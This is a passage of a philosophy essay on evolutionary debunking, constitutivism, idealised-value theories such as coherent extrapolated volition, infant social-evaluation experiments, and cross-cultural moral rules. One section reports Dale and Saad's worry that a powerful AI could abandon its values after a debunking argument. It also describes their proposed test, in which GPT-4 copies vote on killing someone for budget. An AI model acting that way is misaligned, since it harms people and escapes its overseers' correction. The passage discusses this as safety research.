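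If Sinhababu's whole argument worked, it would supply a complete morality. An experience exactly like the mother's would be just as good in someone else, so she would have to count other people's pleasure too. Sinhababu adds what he takes to be conceptual truths, such as that a state of affairs is better the more goodness it contains, and an action is better the more it helps bring about such a state. The mother would then have a reason to feed her own child and the stranger's, and no basic reason to put her own first. She would keep her ideas about owing only where they increased pleasure. Someone who accepts only that pain is bad, without the scepticism about everything else, can conclude much less, namely that the fact that something hurts counts against doing it. Introspection also gives her no obvious way to compare the strength of her own pain with a stranger's.

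### Equal concern for everyone

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". He found it just as credible that a person should pursue her own good, and he could not reconcile the two. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to decide between the two principles in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012).

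Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out de Lazari-Radek and Singer's reasoning. Selection can explain why people think they owe more to their own children, whether or not they do, and why they put themselves first. It could also favour helping strangers who might become trading partners, or leaving strangers alone if their group might take revenge. But it would not favour caring about strangers for their own sake. So if someone thinks carefully and finds it self-evident that a stranger's good matters as much as her own, selection does not explain her belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute the belief to her capacity to reason, which helped her ancestors survive but also lets her grasp truths of no use for survival.

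The mother once found an argument about distant hungry children compelling, then went back to her old view. On this account, her reasoning led her to accept the argument, and she went back because of selection.

Critics have offered less flattering explanations of her brief conversion. Cosker-Rowland reports that Kahane and Vavova both objected to an earlier argument of Singer's on the grounds that concern for everybody may be concern for relatives, extended by reasoning. If the original concern came from a cause unconnected with truth, reasoning from it doesn't remove the problem. Folke Tersman suggested a cultural explanation instead, since Christian ethics has deeply influenced impartial moral theories.

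De Lazari-Radek and Singer point to thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions who endorsed something like equal concern. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which borrows their title, answers that these traditions mostly base beneficence on roles and reciprocity, which is far from Sidgwick's impersonal principle. Crisp also questions whether egoism is easier to debunk than impartiality. Selection would favour concern for both oneself and one's relatives, so it explains pure egoism no better than pure impartiality. The usefulness of self-interest doesn't discredit it, just as the usefulness of arithmetic doesn't cast doubt on 7 + 5 = 12.

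Kahane's main objection is more damaging. The principle of equal concern gives everyone's good the same weight, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is "empty of content" without an account of well-being. As utilitarians, they would naturally define well-being as happiness and the absence of suffering. But hardly any evaluative belief is easier to explain by natural selection than the belief that pain is bad.

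If they accepted that an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, they would have to give up the belief that pain is bad along with the mother's partiality. They would then have to care equally about everyone's good with no idea what it was. They could instead defend the belief that pain is bad by saying that it survives rational reflection, or that they are more certain of it than of any argument against it, but many parents would say the same about what they owe their children. Kahane adds that if people purged their values of evolutionary influence, the values left might include a life of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

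De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution debunked every theory of well-being, this would give no theory an advantage over the others. Kahane compares them to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great and then discover that someone brainwashed them all. He says the members should not simply carry on disagreeing.

Defenders of equal concern would do better to borrow Sinhababu's argument. If introspection shows directly that pain is bad, that belief has support that the mother's belief about her child lacks. Kahane notes that this is quite different from appealing to a general capacity for reason. It also requires that people can introspect the badness of pain in addition to the pain itself, which he doubts. On this defence, equal concern can guide action only if that step, the most doubtful in the case for pleasure, succeeds.

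### Keeping the suspicion local

De Lazari-Radek and Singer need a *local* debunking argument, one that undermines some ethical beliefs but not others. Kahane, Tersman and Vavova doubt that such arguments can avoid also undermining the beliefs their users want to keep. Cosker-Rowland thinks these doubts go too far, and begins by correcting the principle behind the arguments.

A common version of the principle is too strong. It says that a belief loses its justification if the person would have held it even if it were false. Jurors who have seen fingerprints, DNA evidence and eyewitness testimony against a defendant would believe he was guilty even if a vast conspiracy had framed him, because they would have seen the same evidence. Their belief is still justified, because they have no good reason to think there was a conspiracy.

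Cosker-Rowland's version requires good reason to believe that a particular cause makes the belief seem true, and the cause must be one that we should expect to make it seem true even if it were false. A critic would therefore need some historical evidence that Christianity produced the belief in equal concern, not just the possibility that it did. For philosophers who grew up in countries with a long Christian history, that evidence may not be hard to find. There is also very good reason to think that selection made pain seem bad. The corrected principle allows debunking to be local, but it doesn't draw the line where de Lazari-Radek and Singer need it. Kahane also warns that authors tend to find evolutionary explanations for the moral views they already reject.

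Cosker-Rowland thinks local debunking is easiest for people who hold that a person's reasons depend on her desires. On this view, a sufferer's desire to be rid of her pain can give her a reason regardless of what produced that desire. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold a more objective view of reasons. Cosker-Rowland argues that some people with more objective views can also debunk locally, but aims only to show that this is possible and takes the evolutionary claims for granted.

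Crisp offers a more modest version of equal concern. He asks us to imagine two acts that involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to prefer the one that produces more. He is now less sure that a person has a reason to put herself first. If we visited other planets, he says, we would find it stranger to meet rational beings who wasted happiness for no reason than to meet some who were completely unselfish. This brings him closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer than he once was, although he also thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when others just as capable disagree with them.

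Crisp's principle is hard to reject because it commits people to so little. It gives them a reason to produce more happiness, but other considerations can outweigh that reason, and the mother could say her child's special claim is one of them. If she accepted full equal concern instead, she would have to give both children's good equal weight, but she would still need to know what was good for each of them.

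### What anyone who acts must accept

Christine Korsgaard doesn't look for a belief with better origins than the rest. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that certain norms bind anyone who acts, whatever made her the person she is. Philosophers call this approach *constitutivism*, because it derives norms from what constitutes action or agency. Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, counts her book among the landmarks of a consensus, which he opposes, that ethics rests on norms of agency. Roughly, she argues:

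1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They need a reason before they can go ahead.
2. A person finds her reasons in descriptions under which she values herself, such as mother, friend or citizen. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*.
3. She could give up many of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs such identities because she is a creature who acts for reasons. So if she takes any of them seriously, she must value being that kind of creature, which Korsgaard calls her *humanity*.
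5. Reasons are not private to one person. So she must value humanity in other people as well.

If the argument works, constructivists no longer have to accept every consistent set of values. They could tell a man with monstrous values that he had overlooked something his own actions committed him to.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a commentary printed in the same book, imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels its demands as obligations. Korsgaard grants that in a sense he does have those obligations, but thinks that further reflection would lead him to give up the role. Whether reflection would do so depends on the last two steps of her argument. Her case for the fifth draws on Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible. She thinks that if you shout at someone to stop hurting you, he can't hear your words as mere noise, and that in understanding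 them he acknowledges that you have given him a reason. But the Mafioso could understand that you want him to stop without thinking that this gives *him* a reason.

Enoch's objection would apply even if all five steps were sound. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines someone who learns that all agents necessarily have a certain aim and replies that he is content to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Someone who moves chess pieces to make pretty patterns isn't playing chess, so telling him that his last move exposed the king is no criticism unless he has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks people would likewise need a reason to be agents, and that this reason can't come from the aims agents have.

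Luca Ferrero answers in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that nobody can step outside agency to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is already something agents do. A shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already exercising agency by asking. Chess is different, because a player can stop playing and still consider whether the game is worth playing.

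Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because a man who could never stop playing chess might still not care whether he won. But if Enoch wants a reason that doesn't depend on agency, it is unclear what could satisfy him. His demand resembles asking people to justify trusting their senses without using them, which Vavova thought no one could do.

Even so, Ferrero's reply protects only the norms that an agent can't do without. It may be impossible to act without some concern for taking the means to one's ends, or for avoiding plans that defeat each other. The Mafioso meets both requirements when he plans a robbery well. If these are the only norms of agency, they give the woman who values obedience no new way to examine that value, as long as her obedience is consistent.

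If Korsgaard's whole argument worked, it would supply much more. The mother could still have special obligations to her child, since they come from one of her practical identities, but her duty to respect the stranger and his child would limit them. The obedient woman would have a reason to object to her upbringing, because it taught her not to use her capacity to reflect, which she must value in herself. The argument would help less against the lion-like men who kill other men's infants. Infants can't yet step back from their impulses and ask for reasons, so Korsgaard would need a further argument to show that respect for humanity extends to them.

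## What an idealised version of a person would value

The woman who prizes obedience could ask what she would value if she knew more and thought more clearly. She might not need to find a conviction that her parents didn't influence. Many philosophers think the answer to her question determines what is good for her, whatever she wants now. The proposal appeals to people who doubt value realism but still think a person can be wrong about her own values.

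It relies on *idealisation*, a procedure that improves a person, for instance by giving her full information:

> X is valuable for a person if and only if, *and because*, she would value X after the procedure.

The words "and because" separate this view from realism. A realist could agree that a well-informed person would value the right things, but would say that she had noticed value that didn't depend on her attitudes. On the idealising view, her improved attitudes *make* those things valuable for her. The idealising view is a form of constructivism, and Street's reflective equilibrium is one procedure it could use.

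### From ideal observers to better-informed selves

An early version, proposed by Roderick Firth in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), concerned morality. It held, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal stake or passions. The observer isn't the mother or anyone else in particular, though it might still approve of mothers who put their own children first.

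*Full-information theories* replace the observer with an improved version of the person herself. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the best judges of which of two pleasures was better were people acquainted with both. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind.

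A fully informed person would not want a map, though her actual self may need one. Peter Railton therefore asked, in papers from 1986, what the informed self would want her *actual* self to want. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) applies a similar idea to reasons for action, and requires the improved self to have coherent desires too. Smith hoped that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

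None of this obviously helps the obedient woman, whose obedience already fits everything else she values. Her obedience could also survive any number of vivid reminders, and Brandt would then have to call it rational.

### Errors that information removes

Idealisation works best at correcting false beliefs about how to achieve one's aims. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it contains poison. Another man wants to see someone hanged until he learns that he has been looking at the defence attorney. In both cases, the information changes what the man wants to do but not what he wants to achieve. Any sensible procedure would include the missing fact, and the man would probably be grateful for it.

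Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why someone who thinks values come from our attitudes should prefer improved attitudes to actual ones. People change a watch's battery so that it shows the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong.

Sobel answers that information lets a person respond to what an option is like instead of to a mistaken idea of it. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, in case toothpaste affects the first one. They don't need to know her favourite beforehand, and which flavour it is still depends entirely on her taste.

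This is a good reason to correct someone's picture of her options, but most defenders of idealisation want to correct more than that. Carlsmith imagines a woman choosing a holiday who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who pays each time she swaps one for another. She can learn from more information that she is wasting money, but not which preference to give up.

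### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for idealising a whole species comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who wanted to know what a superhumanly powerful AI should aim at. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*.

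Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, very roughly, what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The full definition has eight clauses:

| Clause | What it means |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| Thought faster | He thinks for longer, or with a better brain, and finds easier ways to get what he wants |
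| Were more the people we wished we were | He loses traits that he wishes he didn't have |
| Had grown up farther together | He develops among other people and their arguments, not alone in a padded cell |
| Converges | Where humanity's path is still unpredictable, the AI keeps options open |
| Coheres | Strong, settled wishes count for more than weak, confused ones, so a clear wish of 10% might offset a vague wish of 60% |
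| Extrapolated as we wish | The procedure uses only the desires that people would want it to use |
| Interpreted as we wish | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself |

The third clause applies to much more than diamonds. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would exclude the killing from Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if his hatred faded. Most people would agree. But the clause removes Fred's hatred because Fred wants to be rid of it, not because hatred is bad. If he were ashamed of his pity instead, the same clause would remove the pity.

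Yudkowsky also names three things that make a volition harder to act on. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess.

In the later *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as superposing all the reflective equilibria humanity might reach and acting on what has the most coherent support among them. So he doesn't assume that each person has only one reflective equilibrium.

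### One mind and many lives

An idealised version of a person has to compare a great many lives to judge which would be best for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, calls this idealised self an "Ideal Advisor". Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attacks the hope for a "birds-eye point of view" that would include every point of view a person might have in the lives open to her.

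Suppose the mother, at twenty, had wanted to know whether to have children. Her adviser could read descriptions of life with children and life without them, but descriptions of parental love may mean little to someone who has never felt it. If the adviser lived through one life after the other, her memories of the first would affect how she experienced the second. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she could compare them only through her notes, which are also descriptions.

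Some ways of living also depend on what a person doesn't know. A villager may be content partly because he has never seriously imagined leaving. An adviser who remembers living in five cities can't feel that contentment.

Sobel objected to full-information theories before he defended the reason for idealising. Murphy (1999) quotes his argument that the human limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do. The mother's evenings with her daughter matter to her partly because she has only so many. It is hard to know how much they would matter to an adviser with unlimited time and attention.

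Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self would have any authority over the actual one. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among the person's motivations. That seems right, but it doesn't help a woman torn between the ideals of a dutiful daughter and an independent one.

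These objections count against a complete ranking of all possible lives, but not against telling a thirsty man about the poison, and they may not prevent a useful comparison of two similar jobs.

### The same experiences in a different order

Even an adviser who could take in every experience would have to do so in some order. Suppose a young woman gives achievement a weight of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means it doesn't matter to her and 1 means nothing else does. Finishing a difficult piece of work moves the weight halfway to 1, and nursing a dying friend moves it halfway to 0.

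- A then B: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375
- B then A: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Her experiences and knowledge are the same in both cases, but she ends up caring about achievement less than about everything else combined in one, and more in the other.

If her starting weight is w, her final weight is (w + 1)/4 when A comes before B, and w/4 + 1/2 when B comes before A. These differ by 1/4 whatever w is. Two women who start at 0 and 1 and have the experiences in the same order also end up 1/4 apart. In this example, the order of a woman's experiences affects her final weight as much as the largest possible difference in starting weight.

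More experience doesn't make the weight settle. If A and B keep alternating, the starting weight soon makes almost no difference, but the weight keeps moving between about 2/3 after each A and about 1/3 after each B.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real values change this way. If A added 0.1 and B subtracted 0.1, the order wouldn't matter. It matters here because the effect of each experience depends on the weight the woman already has, which is a case of interaction. This is at least a plausible description of how people change, since a promotion probably means something different to someone whose friend has just died.

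It is hard to say what could make one order correct. The ice-cream testers vary the order because they want to know how the flavour tastes without toothpaste. But nobody can say that finishing the work similarly distorts a person's judgment without first deciding that achievement matters less than it seems to just after finishing. A realist could prefer whichever order is more likely to lead to the truth, but on the idealising view there is no independent truth to find. One could use the order in which people usually have such experiences, but that depends on when they start work and when their friends fall ill, which has no obvious bearing on what they should value.

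The woman could choose the order herself, but she might approve of either one afterwards. If she ends at 0.625, she may think that finishing the work saved her from despair. If she ends at 0.375, she may think that she learned what matters from her friend's illness. Averaging the results gives 0.5, but that is a third procedure, and she wouldn't have that weight after either order.

### How to choose the procedure

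Carlsmith, who had regarded something like the idealising view as his best guess, thinks a similar problem affects the whole procedure. A blow to the head can also change what someone values, so there must be some way to say which changes are improvements. He considers three ways of choosing a procedure:

1. without appealing to the person's attitudes
2. by appealing to the attitudes she actually has
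3. by appealing to the attitudes she would have after idealisation

If the choice ignores the mother's attitudes, full information is the best candidate, since a person who knew everything would have nothing left to learn. But she could know everything about the stranger's child and still not know how to weigh that child's claim against her daughter's. The procedure might also require her to be calm, or to imagine the stranger's hunger vividly, but the facts don't show that a calm judgement is better than a passionate one. Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires a similar assumption about which behaviour counts as error.

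A fully informed self could also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain to him why this is better than a field of happy puppies. He would agree with it if he went through the process that produced it, but it isn't clear that this should persuade him now. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes, but an altruist who hasn't read it could reasonably call it brainwashing.

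Using the person's actual attitudes to choose the procedure seems more respectful. But she may be as divided about procedures as about everything else, and it is unclear why her views about procedures should take priority over her other values. Those views could also be mistaken. The obedient woman might well choose a procedure in which she takes her doubts to her elders and accepts what they tell her.

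A procedure for idealising a person's values can't be ruled out just by saying that she would reject it if she were better informed and more independent. That appeals to the attitudes she would have after idealisation, and someone still has to say which idealisation. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Requiring only that the person approve of the procedure afterwards would allow successful brainwashing, since its victims are glad it happened. Adding supervision, with ten copies of the person checking each step for a thousand years, leaves it unclear why there shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years.

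Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to start somewhere: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." In his plan, programmers write a first procedure that is good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer, and the preferred one then replaces it. He admits that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different stable results. If they do, the programmers' choice of starting point will settle part of what humanity "really" wants. He suggests that the process could survey the possible starting points and check whether one is best, but that again requires a standard for "best".

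### Convergence, choice and advice

Perhaps most reasonable procedures for idealising a person would lead to roughly the same values. Complete agreement seems unlikely, but Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. A plan that nearly all of those versions would reject is probably a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else.

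This would be a robust reading of some of his values. It wouldn't show that they were uncontaminated, because all idealised versions of a person start from the same upbringing.

Another reply lets the actual person choose among several idealised selves who are equally well informed and coherent. She could compare them and choose one to trust, much as people choose a trustee who will look after their interests without taking orders from them. People already make similar choices when they pick a role model, or turn down a promotion because they don't want to become the sort of person who would enjoy the job. None of the idealised selves would drink the poison, so trusting any of them would not lead her to make that mistake.

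Her choice might well have authority, like that of the patient who wrote down which treatments she would refuse, but it needn't be robust. She is still the uninformed person whom idealisation was meant to improve, and her choice could depend on which candidate she met first. The obedient woman, for example, might pick the most obedient candidate.

Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers. What he would value after some idealising procedure is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. A friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith puts more trust in an adviser who is less ideal and more like him, such as a ghost who isn't much cleverer than he is but can go anywhere and see what Carlsmith's actions do to people.

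Yudkowsky is also more cautious about the values of our distant future selves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Later in the essay, he has doubts about building such rules into the first procedure, because they could make a bad procedure harder to replace.

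If we treat idealised selves as advisers, we give up the claim that they settle what people should value, but we keep much of what is useful about them. The mother can ask what she would think after a month with the stranger's child, and learn something from the answer without assuming that her later self would be right about everything.

### When debunking reaches the criterion

Someone who distrusts human values might hope to avoid relying on them by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, or whatever people would want after idealisation. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that choosing such a criterion also takes an evaluative judgement. If the influence of natural selection discredits all our evaluative judgements, it discredits this one too. Their argument extends Street's worry about contaminated tools to the choice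 of tool.

Suppose a designer picks a procedure because it gives everybody a fair say. If natural selection gave us our ideas of fairness because they helped our ancestors cooperate, a debunker can challenge the choice of procedure as well as the values it produces. The debunker can also challenge the choice of whose wishes to include, if that choice rests on an evolved preference for one's own group.

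Constructivism doesn't remove the problem entirely. Dale and Saad imagine a man who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief if he were fully informed, because of certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against his belief, even if moral truth depends on his own attitudes. This is how idealisation is meant to work, since the man learns something he would care about, but the choice of idealisation procedure is harder to defend.

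How much this matters depends on how sweeping the debunking argument is. Dale and Saad say that arguments against all our values are arguably the least plausible, and Vavova's reply that nobody can show a criterion is mistaken without relying on some evaluative judgements applies to them. A narrower argument is more dangerous. Most people think a fair procedure shouldn't ignore outsiders, so evidence that designers had excluded them out of tribal feeling would count against the procedure by the designers' own standards.

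Dale and Saad worry that a powerful AI might encounter a debunking argument and change its values disastrously, though they don't claim to know which of these arguments are sound. They therefore propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. Human overseers could update the members if the parliament made mistakes.

Dale and Saad illustrate this with a proposed test that uses three copies of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. One copy answers as a utilitarian, one as a believer in moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The testers give them fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolutionary history unrelated to moral truth. The copies then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the victim is imaginary. A single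 vote against prevents the killing. If all three vote in favour, this version of the parliament is unsafe. Dale and Saad don't report any results.

A parliament that usually does nothing is safe only where inaction is safe, which Dale and Saad admit rules out combat and motorway driving. Its members also need to make different mistakes, but three copies of one model may share most of their flaws, whatever roles they play. Dale and Saad suggest varying the design and training data too. But if all the members learn mainly from human writing, a false belief that selection gave to nearly everyone could still win every vote.

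## Infants and the values that all societies share

The people whose writing a language model learns from all grew up in some culture. Infants have had much less time to absorb one, so their preferences might show what people value before culture has much influence. Anthropologists and survey researchers look for values that don't depend on culture by asking what very different cultures have in common. Neither approach could show values free of all influence, since natural selection may have shaped anything they found, but both might remove the influence of culture.

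### The climber, the helper and the hinderer

The best-known infant experiment comes from the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who published *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* in 2007. As Hamlin (2015) describes it in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, a wooden circle with large eyes, the climber, goes easily up a gentle slope and then fails twice to get up a steep one. On its third attempt, either a helper pushes it to the top from below and it bounces up and down as though pleased, or a hinderer pushes it back down from above. Infants watched the two endings in turn until their attention had dropped by half. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer, and the infants could reach for either. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

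Other infants saw a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. They chose the shape that pushed it up as often as the shape that pushed it down, so a preference for upward pushes doesn't explain the result. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom suggested that the capacity to evaluate others by how they treat one another might be "universal and unlearned".

Hamlin and Wynn added two scenes in *Young Infants Prefer Prosocial to Antisocial Others* (2011). In the first, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and another puppet either helps lift the lid or slams it shut. Three-quarters of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In the second, a puppet drops its ball, and another puppet either rolls it back or runs off with it. Five-month-olds tended to reach for the puppet that returned the ball. Three-month-olds, who are too young to reach reliably, looked more at that puppet.

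### Whether infants simply liked the bouncing

Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber in the hill scene bounced only after the helper's push. They thought infants might simply enjoy bouncing and reach for whichever shape they associated with it. In their own videos, ten-month-olds preferred the hinderer when the climber bounced only at the bottom of the hill, and showed no preference when it bounced at both the top and the bottom.

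Hamlin replied that the climber in Scarf's videos had loose pupils, which left it looking downhill much of the time, so the infants may not have realised that it wanted to go up. She showed infants the videos from both laboratories. The climber bounced at the top in both, but 20 of 24 infants chose the helper with her videos and only 9 of 24 did with Scarf's. She then made new videos that separated the bounce from the gaze. The helper was chosen by 19 of 25 infants when the climber looked uphill but never bounced, and by 12 of 25 when it bounced but didn't keep looking uphill.

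Bouncing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the dispute isn't quite over. Hamlin didn't reproduce Scarf's result with Scarf's own video, which suggests that something else differed between the laboratories. The difference between her last two groups was also modest, and chance would produce one that large about one time in 25. And an infant who liked whichever shape moved the climber towards where the climber was looking would behave the same way. Such an infant would be close to understanding a goal, though not to approving of kindness.

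### Failed replications

Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated the box experiment twice. The first team followed the published description. Hamlin then sent detailed advice, and a second team followed her script for offering the puppets, played soft music and put animal stickers on the curtain. Neither team found a significant preference for the helper.

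Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the Hamlin laboratory's animations of the hill. They sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions and began the experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Exactly half of the infants chose the helper.

The largest attempt was ManyBabies 4, part of a collaboration between infant laboratories. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, report it in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analyzed data from 567 of them. Slightly fewer than half of the infants who saw a climber chose the helper, while 55.85% of those who saw an inanimate object instead chose the shape that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ significantly from chance or from each other.

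| Experiment | Scene | Age | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | Hill | 6 months | 12 of 12 |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | Hill | 10 months | 14 of 16 |
| Salvadori and colleagues, first team | Box | 9 months | 15 of 24 |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second team | Box | 9 months | 12 of 24 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | Hill | 14 to 16 months | 16 of 32 |
| Lucca and colleagues | Hill | 5.5 to 10.5 months | 49.34% |

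The small replications are less damaging than they look. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian, cited by Schlingloff and colleagues, combined 26 studies and estimated that 64% of infants reach for the kinder character. Salvadori's first team got almost the same figure, 62.5%. If 64% is right, about 7% of studies with 32 infants would find 16 or fewer choosing the helper. But only about one study in 2,000 would get a result as strong as the original 26 of 28. Margoni and Surian also found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in those by others, and warned that some failures may not have been published.

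The ManyBabies 4 result is much harder to explain as bad luck. A study of several hundred infants would almost certainly have detected a true rate of 64%. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that the laboratories tested soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when infants may have been wary of an unfamiliar experimenter. That could partly explain the result, but it can't explain the failures before the pandemic. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), writing for the ManyBabies collaboration in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say it is difficult to tell whether the problem lay in the phenomenon, the hill scene or something else, such as the pandemic.

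### Looking instead of reaching

Woo and colleagues avoided the unfamiliar experimenter by testing infants at home over a video call. Twenty-four eleven-month-olds watched the ball scene, in which one rabbit always returned the ball and the other always took it. Then both rabbits appeared on the screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" Twenty-two of the infants looked longer at the helper. On average, the infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6 seconds.

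This is a strong result from a small sample, and it may depend on the scene. In Margoni and Surian's meta-analysis, 77% of infants preferred a character who gave to one who took, but only 63% preferred a helper to a hinderer. The ball scene involves both kinds of behaviour, so the infants may have responded mainly to the taking.

The preference was also much weaker when the rabbit puppets behaved a little more like real people, who are not always consistent. In a second experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never changed. The infants looked somewhat longer at the kinder rabbit on average, but only 27 of 48 looked at it more than at the other, and two of the three analyses found no reliable preference. When the opposite act came first instead of last, 35 of 69 looked more at the kinder rabbit, as would be expected by chance.

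The meaning of a longer look is also unclear. McMillan and colleagues list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possibilities, and say that infant experiments rarely distinguish between them. Even a preference for one character needn't be approval. In 2018 Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported that bonobos, tested in a similar way, preferred those who hindered, and suggested that this was because bonobos are attracted to dominant individuals. An infant might likewise reach for whoever seems more useful to be near, without judging that the hinderer did something wrong.

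### What an infant has learned by six months

Even if the next large study finds a clear preference for helpers at six months, that would not show the preference is unlearned. By that age, an infant has been hungry, stuck or cold many hundreds of times, and somebody has usually come to help. She could have learned from this, without language or moral lessons, that good things follow when one person helps another.

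Infants' experience affects some of their preferences. In the first ManyBabies project, 67 laboratories tested whether infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that many adults use with babies. Infants did prefer it overall, but McMillan and colleagues report that the preference was stronger among those growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings.

Younger infants have had less time to learn, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. A better test might compare infants of the same age whose families had treated them very differently. If the preference didn't vary with their experience, the case that it is unlearned would be stronger. Failing to find a preference in infants wouldn't rule out an unlearned one, since some inherited traits, such as adult teeth, appear late.

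An unlearned preference would most likely come from natural selection, so Street could treat it as another of the wordless tendencies her argument begins with. It would also differ greatly from most adult values. The infant in the hill experiment shows no sign of thinking that the helper *owed* the climber a push, or that she would owe one herself. If Hamlin is right, infants may have one of the things that the mother's belief about her child develops from, without having the belief itself.

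### Seven rules in sixty societies

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for rules that adults everywhere accept, in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
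- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting what others already possess

They then searched a large archive of ethnographies (written accounts of how people in particular societies live) for passages about these behaviours in 60 societies. Coders judged whether the people in each passage thought the behaviour good or bad. In all but one of many hundreds of cases, the people thought it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

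The researchers did not find all seven rules in every society. That may mean little, since an ethnographer studying canoes might not mention how people divide disputed goods. More importantly, they found almost no society in which people disapproved of the behaviours these rules prescribe. Ethnographers would have easily noticed such disapproval and had good reason to write about it.

But the method makes agreement easier to find in two ways. The researchers chose behaviours they expected people to approve of, and left out subjects such as food taboos and sexual conduct, where societies are known to differ. They also described the behaviours very generally. People may all agree that they should help relatives but disagree about who counts as a relative and how much help to give.

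### Why societies might agree

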